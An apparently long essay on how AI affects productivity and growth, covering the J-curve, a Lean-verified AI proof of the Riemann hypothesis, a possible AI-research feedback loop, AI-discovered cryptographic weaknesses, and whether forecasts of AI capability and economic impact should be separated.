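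Benefits that people don't pay for can still be substantial. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large benefits to households from online shopping and good home internet, but those are broad technologies. If 100 million chess players each valued free engines at $100 a year, which is a generous assumption, the total would be $10 billion, or less than 0.01% of world output. A good medicine could be worth far more to patients than its price, so if AlphaFold leads to several, GDP will understate its benefits. Those medicines do not exist yet, so mismeasurement cannot explain AlphaFold's limited effect on medicine so far.

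### AI in the American figures for 2026

General-purpose AI models are the obvious place to look for a new J-curve, but this is difficult because the national accounts have no line that measures AI's economic effect, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. Spending on AI is much easier to see. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) reports that investment in data centres and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP.

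Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much the boom had added to GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to American output. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom had raised GDP by about 0.6%. Other estimates are higher. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports one from Torsten Slok. Differences in how economists treat imports can easily produce a gap this large.

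These effects come from spending money, and a boom in building almost anything would have had similar ones. Furman leaves productivity gains from using AI out of the simulation and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large". In July he had guessed at their size, as the Chinese journalist 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Output per hour had grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total, and AI had perhaps contributed half a percentage point of that 14%.

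Furman's description of individual firms fits the J-curve well. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now, while most have barely started. Perhaps a tenth have worked it out and gained a lot. He expects the others to follow and productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which would repeat the late 1990s but fall well short of a second Industrial Revolution.

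Economists disagree about whether the productivity rise predicted by the J-curve has begun. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (February 2026), Ma reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the J-curve's "harvest phase". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve find that AI's effect on overall productivity is still small and that the recent improvement mostly began before generative AI spread. The Fed economists have the better case, because generative AI can't have caused an improvement that began before it was in use.

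### Telling delay from a lasting limit

Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have bet $400 on how fast productivity will grow this decade, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Brynjolfsson wins if American output per hour grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. If Furman's figure of 2.1% a year so far is right, growth of about 1.3% a year from mid-2026 would be enough for Brynjolfsson to win. He could win even if AI added nothing to productivity, so the bet is a poor test of whether AI's effects are delayed.

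Comparing industries would be more informative. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts American industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grows faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but it already did before generative AI. If AI's effects are delayed, this gap should widen in the next few years, and then growth should pick up in other industries too, as it did across manufacturing in the 1920s. If the gap stays the same while firms use AI more heavily, the claim that the effects are delayed will become hard to defend.

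Light use of AI cannot settle whether its effects are delayed or face a lasting limit. Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describe adoption that is widespread but shallow, and measured gains lag behind the ones they perceive. The best evidence will come from firms that have already redesigned their work around AI. If the effects are merely delayed, these firms' lead over similar firms should keep growing for several years after the redesign. If there is a lasting limit, the early gain should level off as staff spend more and more of their time on whatever AI cannot do.

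That remaining work may turn out to be checking. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that AI, unlike spreadsheets, makes plausible mistakes that only an expert can catch. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14%, but in a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI tools. Such results date quickly because newer models make different and often fewer mistakes. If people spend less time checking as models improve, the obstacle was temporary. If firms still need an expert to sign off every result from a system that is almost never wrong, the limit comes from the law or the need for someone to take responsibility, and better models will not remove it.

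## When one superhuman skill could be enough

If slow complementary tasks, small cost shares and skills that do not transfer explain why narrow systems changed so little, one skill could still have a very large effect where those reasons fail. That could happen under any of four conditions:

- The skill needs few slow inputs.
- The task is the bottleneck for everything else, or takes up a large share of all costs.
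- The skill improves the machines that have it.
- The skill does harm, because breaking one part of a system can stop the whole.

### Proofs that need only a checker

A proof is finished once somebody has found and checked it, whereas a new drug has to pass years of trials. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to any size. The proof is more than 250,000 pages long, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

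The proof is too long for any referee to read, but its 17 million lines are written in Lean, the language DeepMind used for AlphaProof, so computers could check it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded the checks as they ran. All 175,187 parts compiled without an error on the day of release, and one independently written checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People still had to make sure that the theorem Alpöge had proved was the Riemann hypothesis, but experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem matched it.

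Checking a human proof can take much longer. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians are still working through a rival draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and showed to colleagues months ago. Masullo's draft has 900 pages, and Claude's proof is nearly 300 times as long.

Mathematics changed within about six months. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first fairly well-known problem to be settled this way. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and carries a million-dollar prize. In October it released 706 significant results at once.

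Claude is a general model, so its success does not show that a narrow system can transform a field. The narrow system here is Lean's checker, which only verifies proofs but does so far more reliably than any referee. It had a limited effect on mathematics while people had to write every proof for it by hand. The checker became much more valuable once a machine could supply proofs as long as Alpöge's, which is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written.

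Benjamin Jones expects very capable AI to speed up progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics, and much less where experiments are a large share of the work, as in drug development or particle physics. In his model of a laboratory, infinitely good machines make progress 22,500 times as fast if people keep 1% of their tasks, but only nine times as fast if people keep half.

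Even a field that changes this much may have little effect on the economy. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books had already worked out what would follow from it. No industry needed a proof in order to proceed. The proof could matter more if its ideas turn out to be useful elsewhere, and Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that people prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics. But the proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet say whether it contains any. Understanding it may take months, even though checking it took a day, so this field still depends on a slow input.

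Alpöge believes that the work is "one dawn across science of something far greater", but Williams acknowledges that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems may still struggle to plan a wedding. Mathematical skill should carry over best to work that can be checked easily and reliably, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A model that reasons equally well about proteins will produce better hypotheses, but a laboratory still has to test them.

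### A task large enough to matter

In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), Charles Jones says that more than 80% of American workers farmed 200 years ago and fewer than 3% do today. That shift raised the number of workers free to do other jobs from about 20 in every hundred to about 97. Even if nobody had become better at those other jobs, the country could have produced almost five times as much of everything except food. The same calculation for adding up figures gave a maximum gain of about 1%.

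But a fivefold gain over 200 years is only about 0.8% a year. It also took many inventions, including reapers, tractors, better seed and railways to carry the grain, so farming is a poor example of a single skill.

Synthetic fertiliser is a better example. Crops need nitrogen in a form their roots can absorb, and before the twentieth century farmers got it from manure, from crops such as clover, and from deposits shipped from South America. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and the company BASF opened the first factory in 1913. The environmental scientist Vaclav Smil estimated that by 2000 about 40% of the world's people depended on food grown with nitrogen from this process. That was roughly 2.4 billion people, more than the world's population in 1900.

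A process that makes only ammonia could have a large effect because lack of nitrogen was holding back harvests across much of the world. Fertiliser was always a small part of total spending, so a calculation from its cost share would have badly underestimated that effect. Farmers also needed shorter wheat varieties, because heavily fertilised wheat grew tall and fell over. Most of the growth in fertiliser use came after 1950, almost forty years after the first factory opened. American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, but this figure does not measure the main effect, which was on how many people the world could feed.

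No single task today takes up close to 80% of American labour, so a narrow system would need to remove a bottleneck, as fertiliser did. In medicine, such a system might predict which drugs would work in patients. By the Eli Lilly estimates used earlier, a company with no failures would spend $264 million per approved drug instead of $873 million, so it could develop more than three times as many drugs on the same budget. Free protein structures would let a company develop 0.8% more. The prediction program would be much harder to build, though, because it would have to learn from human trials, which are slow and expensive.

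### AI that does AI research

A system that was superhuman only at AI research would be as narrow as a chess engine, but it could build successors that were not. If those successors built better ones in turn, the result would be a loop like the flywheel that Charles Jones describes for the whole economy. Inside an AI company the argument has four premises:

1. AI can do most of the work of AI research.
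2. Doing that work faster produces better AI sooner.
3. Each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one.
4. The resulting systems are good at things other than AI research.

There is good evidence that AI can do a growing part of the work. Jones points to Claude Opus 4.5, which did better than any human on Anthropic's two-hour coding exam. PaperBench, a test from 2025, is closer to actual research. AI systems have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, which are split into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system could do 21% of the work. Models that now prove famous theorems would presumably do much better.

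The speed-up inside laboratories is harder to measure. In a 2025 survey, 132 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that AI had made them about 50% more productive on average. But people judge this badly. In the randomised trial where experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, they believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since these two studies, both from 2025, so the true speed-up is probably larger now. Self-reports are still weak evidence of its size.

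Research also speeds up by less than staff productivity rises. If Anthropic's staff really were 50% more productive, research in Benjamin Jones's model, with σ at 0.5, would go about 30% faster with salaries at two thirds of the budget. It would go about 13% faster with salaries at one third, which may be more realistic for a company that spends heavily on computing.

Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends mainly on the third premise. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the quality of an AI system, and each doubling lets AI do research twice as fast but makes the next doubling take 1.5 times as much work. The second doubling then takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each doubling took more than twice as much work as the last, progress would slow down. Benjamin Jones cites evidence that progress gets harder, both in computer chips and in the economy as a whole, so he expects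 a surge in AI to have larger effects at first than later. That evidence does not show whether AI research gets harder slowly enough for the loop to keep accelerating.

The last column of the table adds experiments as a bottleneck. The assumptions are that experiments take up a fifth of the first 12 months, that the number needed also grows by half each time, and that better AI does not speed them up.

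| Doubling | Months if all research speeds up | Months if experiments do not |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9 | 10.8 |
| Third | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 12.2 |
| Fifth | 3.8 | 15.2 |

If everything speeds up, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. That is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions must eventually fail. If experiments stay slow, progress stops accelerating after the second doubling and is soon slower than when it started.

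AI experiments consist mostly of training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A company can write a better program in an afternoon, but building new chip factories and power stations takes years. The automated researchers also run on chips, so a laboratory that uses more of these researchers has fewer chips left for testing their ideas.

People who expect rapid self-improvement reply that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If this exactly offset the growing number of experiments in the table, the experiments would take 2.4 months each time, and the pace would rise towards five times its starting level and stay there. Better researchers may also choose more informative experiments or learn more from small ones, although a method that works in a small model can fail in a much larger one. These replies make a large speed-up plausible, but an unlimited one would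 require nearly every slow step to get faster.

The time people need to check results is another limit. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of getting a machine to do something is falling much faster than the cost of making sure it did the right thing. They think chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code caught on first because users can judge the results in seconds. A researcher who needs half an hour to check each result can check only 16 in an eight-hour day, even if AI agents produce 20,000.

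Catalini and colleagues expect this shortage to get worse. People learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, so companies that give all their junior work to machines will later have fewer experts. AI can be used to check AI, but systems with similar training may miss the same mistakes. Companies may also choose to use unchecked work because they keep the profit while others bear part of the losses when it goes wrong.

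The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best reply to this argument, since people trusted 17 million lines that none of them had read. They trusted it because Lean defines exactly what counts as a valid step and several checkers by different programmers agreed. Parts of AI research are similar. For example, a computer can measure whether a new training method raises a test score. It is much harder to measure whether a new model will behave as its makers intend in situations they never tested. Human checking may therefore slow the loop only if companies insist on it, and a company in a race would be tempted to continue with the measurable work before the model's behavior had been checked.

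Even a loop that worked would not transform the economy at once. Benjamin Jones describes a double bottleneck, in which slow tasks hold back research in each field and the slowest fields then hold back the economy. Much better AI would help most where it could also take over the slow tasks in medicine, construction or energy. But Jones notes that an acceleration far below his tenfold standard for transformative AI would still matter a great deal over time. After 150 years, productivity growth of 2.6% a year would make living standards about 50 times higher, compared with about 15 times at 1.8%.

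### When the skill does harm

A harmful skill can have large effects without making the whole economy more productive. Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. Making a chain much stronger requires improving nearly every link, but breaking any one link makes it useless.

Suppose the weak-link formula has 20 equally important tasks and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Making one task unlimited raises output by about 5%, while cutting it to a hundredth of its usual level lowers output by 83%. The earlier case of electricity has the same imbalance, since losing most of it would do damage far out of proportion to its share of the economy.

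Jones's examples are attacks on the electricity grid, the banks or a virology laboratory. In the Stanford GSB interview, he says that Anthropic's model Mythos already seems able to hack computers as well as the best people can. He at first found slow growth reassuring because it gave society 20 or 30 years to adapt. He became more worried than he had been a year before when he realised that attacks need not be subject to the same delay. He compares the danger to nuclear weapons, which the world has survived so far partly because very few people can launch one.

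Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, became a real example in the autumn of 2026. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that some of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than people had thought. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explained that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The newer post-quantum standards, which governments are introducing to withstand future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are not affected. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

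The repair needs far more slow inputs than the discovery did. On 2 December the US National Security Agency advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to the new standards, and eight large technology companies then urged everyone else to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Most organisations have less expertise and older equipment. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later. The agency also warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can, and no later upgrade will protect those copies.

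So far, the known effects have been on markets and plans. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and the shares of cybersecurity companies soared. But an American official said that nobody was draining bank accounts, and US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes British officials, who also confirmed the discovery and said there was no immediate threat. The episode supports Jones on how quickly a danger can appear, but not yet on how much damage follows.

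Attackers have weak links too. Someone who finds a mathematical weakness still has to turn it into a working attack, get hold of the encrypted data and use what it contains without being stopped. Jones concedes that a terrorist with an AI-designed virus might still need a laboratory to make it. These steps may give defenders time to act, especially if the defenders find the weakness first, as they seem to have done here. The companies argue that this is why they test their models for such abilities before release. But they also point out that other countries have laboratories, and another discoverer might keep a weakness secret.

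A commentary on interest.co.nz makes the case for pessimism about computer security in general, because an attacker needs only one flaw, even the best model will probably miss some, and an attack can begin at once while institutions respond slowly. The damage depends on how many systems share the flaw. A mistake in one hospital's software endangers that hospital, but a flaw in one of the few kinds of cryptography that banks, governments and phone makers all use could endanger all of them. The danger Jones describes is greatest for shared links like this, and smaller where a system has backups or many independent parts.

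Jones has also estimated what it would be worth paying to avoid a catastrophe. If Americans value a life at $10 million, as economists often assume, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than a year's income per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. He thinks $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, would be easy to justify. He acknowledges that the simple version of the calculation leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows for most of the dangers he describes. For cryptography, the remedy already exists, and the main cost is installing it everywhere in time.

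## Whether to forecast ability and impact separately

By December 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, and AI models had found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, but American output per hour was still growing at about 2% a year. Someone who had forecast only that "powerful AI" would arrive by then could argue that it had or that it hadn't. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes an Anthropic prediction for this kind of vagueness and tries to restate it precisely enough to be proved right or wrong.

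A capability milestone is a forecast event defined by what a system can do, while an impact milestone is defined by what changes in the world, such as growth, employment or approved medicines. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI mixes the two, since a system can qualify by the jobs it could do or the change it brings about.

### Three kinds of forecast question

Questions about growth are the easiest to settle. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked people how fast American GDP would grow, after inflation, between the beginning of 2045 and the beginning of 2050. The drawback is that nobody can check the forecasts until 2050, when anyone will be able to calculate the yearly rate from official figures.

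Questions about test results can be answered within days. METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, reports the length of software task a model can complete in more than half of its attempts, measured by how long a human professional would need. In August 2025 the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. A forecaster can predict when a model will reach a month, and testers can check by giving it enough tasks of that length. But a clear result may not reveal much about work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used this measure in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to predict when AI would take over programming, and concede that nobody knows what length of task would be enough, or whether any length would.

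Questions about the jobs a system could do are the hardest to judge. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defines human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The tasks come from an American database of occupations. Nobody is likely to test machines on all of them, so in practice experts would have to give their opinion on whether machines had met the definition.

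Some of these questions look like forecasts of impact but are not. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so good that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. This could come true without any engineer losing a job, because it depends on what the company would choose if it had to. Outsiders cannot observe that preference, and managers inside the company might dispute it.

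### Every task or every job

Small changes in forecasting questions can move the answers by decades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

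In both questions, researchers were told to consider only what would be feasible and to ignore adoption, so these 69 years don't measure how long they expect society to take to adopt the technology. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Before answering the occupation question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, which may have made them more cautious. Some may also have been thinking about adoption, despite the instructions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap from a 2016 survey, in which researchers gave full automation a 50% chance of happening within 122 years.

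The forecasts even depended on the form of the answer. Researchers who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied it was 34 years away.

The researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI's system solved Navier–Stokes after three. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Experts had underestimated that progress, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had underestimated it even more. These errors about ability do not show that the same people were wrong about its effects.

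### A survey that asked about both

Karger and colleagues asked about ability and impact in one survey, which ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took about eight hours to answer, which may be why only 121 of the 4,866 experts they contacted ended up in the sample. Only two of those were from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates, that they had hoped to include.

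Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- With moderate progress, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days. Robots wash up as fast as people, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
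- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory in the world.

A system counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. The scenarios are capability milestones because they don't require anyone to adopt the system.

On average, economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Each figure is the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 will choose that description most often. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert in an earlier survey saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a commenter objected that the answers meant something else. Karger and colleagues quote a June 2025 question, apparently the same one, that asked what percentage of the panel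 would choose each scenario. Someone who expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost sure that most will choose something else.

The table shows the probability each group gave to moderate or rapid progress. The figure for the AI experts comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The other columns show median forecasts of yearly GDP growth, first all things considered and then assuming rapid progress.

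| | Moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth 2025–2029 | The same, if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–2049 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' answers are consistent with each other. For 2025–2029 they expected growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighted by the three probabilities, these average 2.47%, almost exactly their overall forecast.

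Growth of 3.5% a year rather than 2.5% would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050, a large gain but not a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Economists expected total factor productivity to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress. That is about two and a half times the recent rate, below the three to five times that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal require of transformative AI. The economists' reasons came mostly from the history of earlier technologies, above all the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

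The growth forecasts for the first period are a poor test of what AI with these abilities would do, because the period ends at the beginning of 2030 and the scenarios describe the end of that year. An economist could expect extremely capable AI in December 2030 and still forecast ordinary growth up to 2029. The forecasts for 2045–2049 avoid this problem, yet the economists' growth forecast under rapid progress is hardly higher for those years. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that showing historical data beside each question may have kept respondents' forecasts too close to the past.

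### What the economists disagree about

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that people who disagree about the economic effects of AI disagree mainly about how good AI will become. To test this, Karger and colleagues fitted a bell curve to each person's growth forecasts and pooled the curves. They then divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread around their average, into four parts, treating slow and moderate progress as a single scenario.

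| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each economist being very unsure about growth, rather than from disagreement between economists. They disagree far more about the effects of AI than about its progress (16.1% versus 0.3% for the first period).

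The method could have given the opposite answer, as Karger and colleagues illustrate with two imaginary forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to raise growth to 8%. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6%. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement within the scenarios for only 3%.

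The real economists thought rapid progress would matter much less. The published variances imply that on average they expected it to add about one percentage point to growth in 2025–2029. With an effect that small, even extreme disagreement about whether it would happen could not have spread the growth forecasts far. If 14% of the economists had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it would not happen, that disagreement would still have produced only about 5% of the variance, a third of what came from disagreement about the effects of rapid progress.

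The 16.1% includes some disagreement about ability. Economists differed widely on the chance of slow progress, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 16.8% to 60%, but the method cannot separate slow progress from moderate. Since those two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points of growth, this disagreement probably explains no more than one or two of the 16 percentage points. Respondents may also have interpreted the same label differently, though their written explanations suggest that most interpreted it similarly.

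The forecasts for the 2040s have a more serious problem, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and AI will have had fifteen more years to improve by 2045. One economist wrote that all three scenarios would have led to the same abilities by 2050. Two economists who agree about 2030 may therefore disagree about what AI can do in 2045, and the method would count this as disagreement about economics. The result is convincing for the years to 2029 but much less so for the long run.

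The survey also closed before most of 2026 had passed. AI models had not yet solved any famous mathematical problem, and METR had not published its November estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May, a panel of experts and superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI than it had nine months earlier. The 14% for rapid progress is probably the most outdated number in the study.

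Forecasts that assume a scenario should age better, because they do not depend on how likely it is. Some evidence already supports this. Another panel answered a shorter version of the survey between 9 February and 2 March 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study. Yet the panel's economists expected about the same growth under rapid progress, 3.0% a year to 2029 compared with 3.3%. The two groups of economists were different people, so changing opinions may not explain the whole difference in their views about AI.

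### The capability dates of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects far more from AI, and sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the contributors predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. An AI company with this system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The contributors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than the top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

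Their forecast dates moved quickly. In August even Daniel Kokotajlo, the contributor who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the difference. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In Kokotajlo's model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4%. Their other methods, some of which extend recent trends, predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between early 2027 and the middle of 2028.

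Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also complains that people who discuss AI timelines are often talking about different things. He distinguishes between the time until a system has a given ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions no longer make a difference.

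The surveyed economists gave a 14% chance to AI that surpasses people at most tasks by the end of 2030, while the AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds to something comparable three years earlier. The comparison is loose because the economists' scenario also requires excellent robots. The two groups disagree about ability, so Cunningham may be right about the wider debate even though he was wrong about the economists in the survey.

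### Two forecasters

Suppose Anna gives an 80% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by 2030, and Ben gives 50%. Anna thinks that even if AI gains this ability, there is only a 20% chance that the economy will be transformed by 2035, because laws, buildings and habits change slowly. Ben thinks the chance is 80%. Both give a 2% chance of transformation if AI does not gain the ability.

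The overall chance of transformation is the chance that the ability arrives times the chance of transformation if it does, plus the same product for the case in which it does not:

Anna: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.164

Ben: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.41

Anna is more confident than Ben that the ability will arrive, but she thinks transformation is less likely, at about 16% to his 41%. Which of them seems more sceptical about AI therefore depends on whether a journalist asks about ability or transformation. If the ability arrives tomorrow, Anna's forecast of transformation rises to 20% and Ben's to 80%, so the gap grows from 25 points to 60.

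### Reasons to separate them

Once Anna and Ben have given separate numbers, they can see that arguing about benchmarks is mostly a waste of time. If Anna persuaded Ben to adopt her 80% forecast for the ability, his forecast of transformation would rise to 64%, further from hers. They would do better to discuss how quickly hospitals, builders and governments could reorganise.

Separate forecasts are also fairer to score. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose that by 2035 neither the ability nor the transformation has arrived. On transformation, Anna scores 0.03 and Ben 0.17, which makes her look like a much better forecaster. But she did worse on ability, scoring 0.64 to Ben's 0.25. Her good score on transformation came from her belief that the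 economy would absorb such AI slowly, which has not been tested.

Precise capability forecasts let forecasters measure how fast AI is progressing relative to their predictions, which a single date for transformative AI does not. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numerical predictions in the AI Futures Project's scenario with events and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%.

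The strongest practical reason to forecast ability and impact separately is that some harms can occur without economic growth. No one could have predicted the cryptographic weaknesses of 2026 from a GDP forecast. A bank deciding when to upgrade its encryption needs to know when AI will be able to break it.

Growth forecasts can even hide a risk of catastrophe. Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100% if they thought human economic activity would cease, but asked only for the median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. A respondent who saw a 5% chance of the economy ending could therefore enter ordinary numbers for all three.

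### Reasons to keep them together

The main objection to separate forecasts is that the distinction between ability and impact comes from narrow systems and may not hold for general ones. A chess engine could not speed up any other work. AI as capable as the rapid-progress scenario describes could design the drug, run the laboratory, write the application for approval and build the factory. If it also did AI research, it could improve itself, and the remaining obstacles might last only a few years. On this view, economists who forecast 3.5% growth under that scenario have not taken it seriously.

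A person who believes this can still forecast the two separately, by giving transformation a 95% chance if the ability arrives. Others can then see and challenge that belief. The objection is more serious for forecasts that treat ability as one event. AI that can do all office work but cannot repair a pipe leaves many slow tasks in place, and in Jones and Tonetti's simulations the result depends on how fast machines take over such tasks. A useful forecast therefore specifies which abilities will arrive and in what order.

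Impact also affects ability, because AI companies need money for chips. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use the revenue of AI companies as one way to predict when AI will take over programming. If customers found AI disappointing, investors would spend less and AI would take over programming later. This is a problem for Anna, who expects investors to keep funding better AI even though she thinks it will probably change little by 2035. She can reply that AI can be a good business without transforming the economy. AI companies with sales of $1 trillion a year would repay a great deal of investment, yet their sales would equal less than 1% of world output.

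The same connection makes it easy to misread conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming another has happened. A world in which AI progresses rapidly probably also has plenty of cheap electricity, willing investors and relaxed regulators, all of which could raise growth on their own. Karger and colleagues warn that the difference between their scenarios therefore does not isolate the effect of AI itself.

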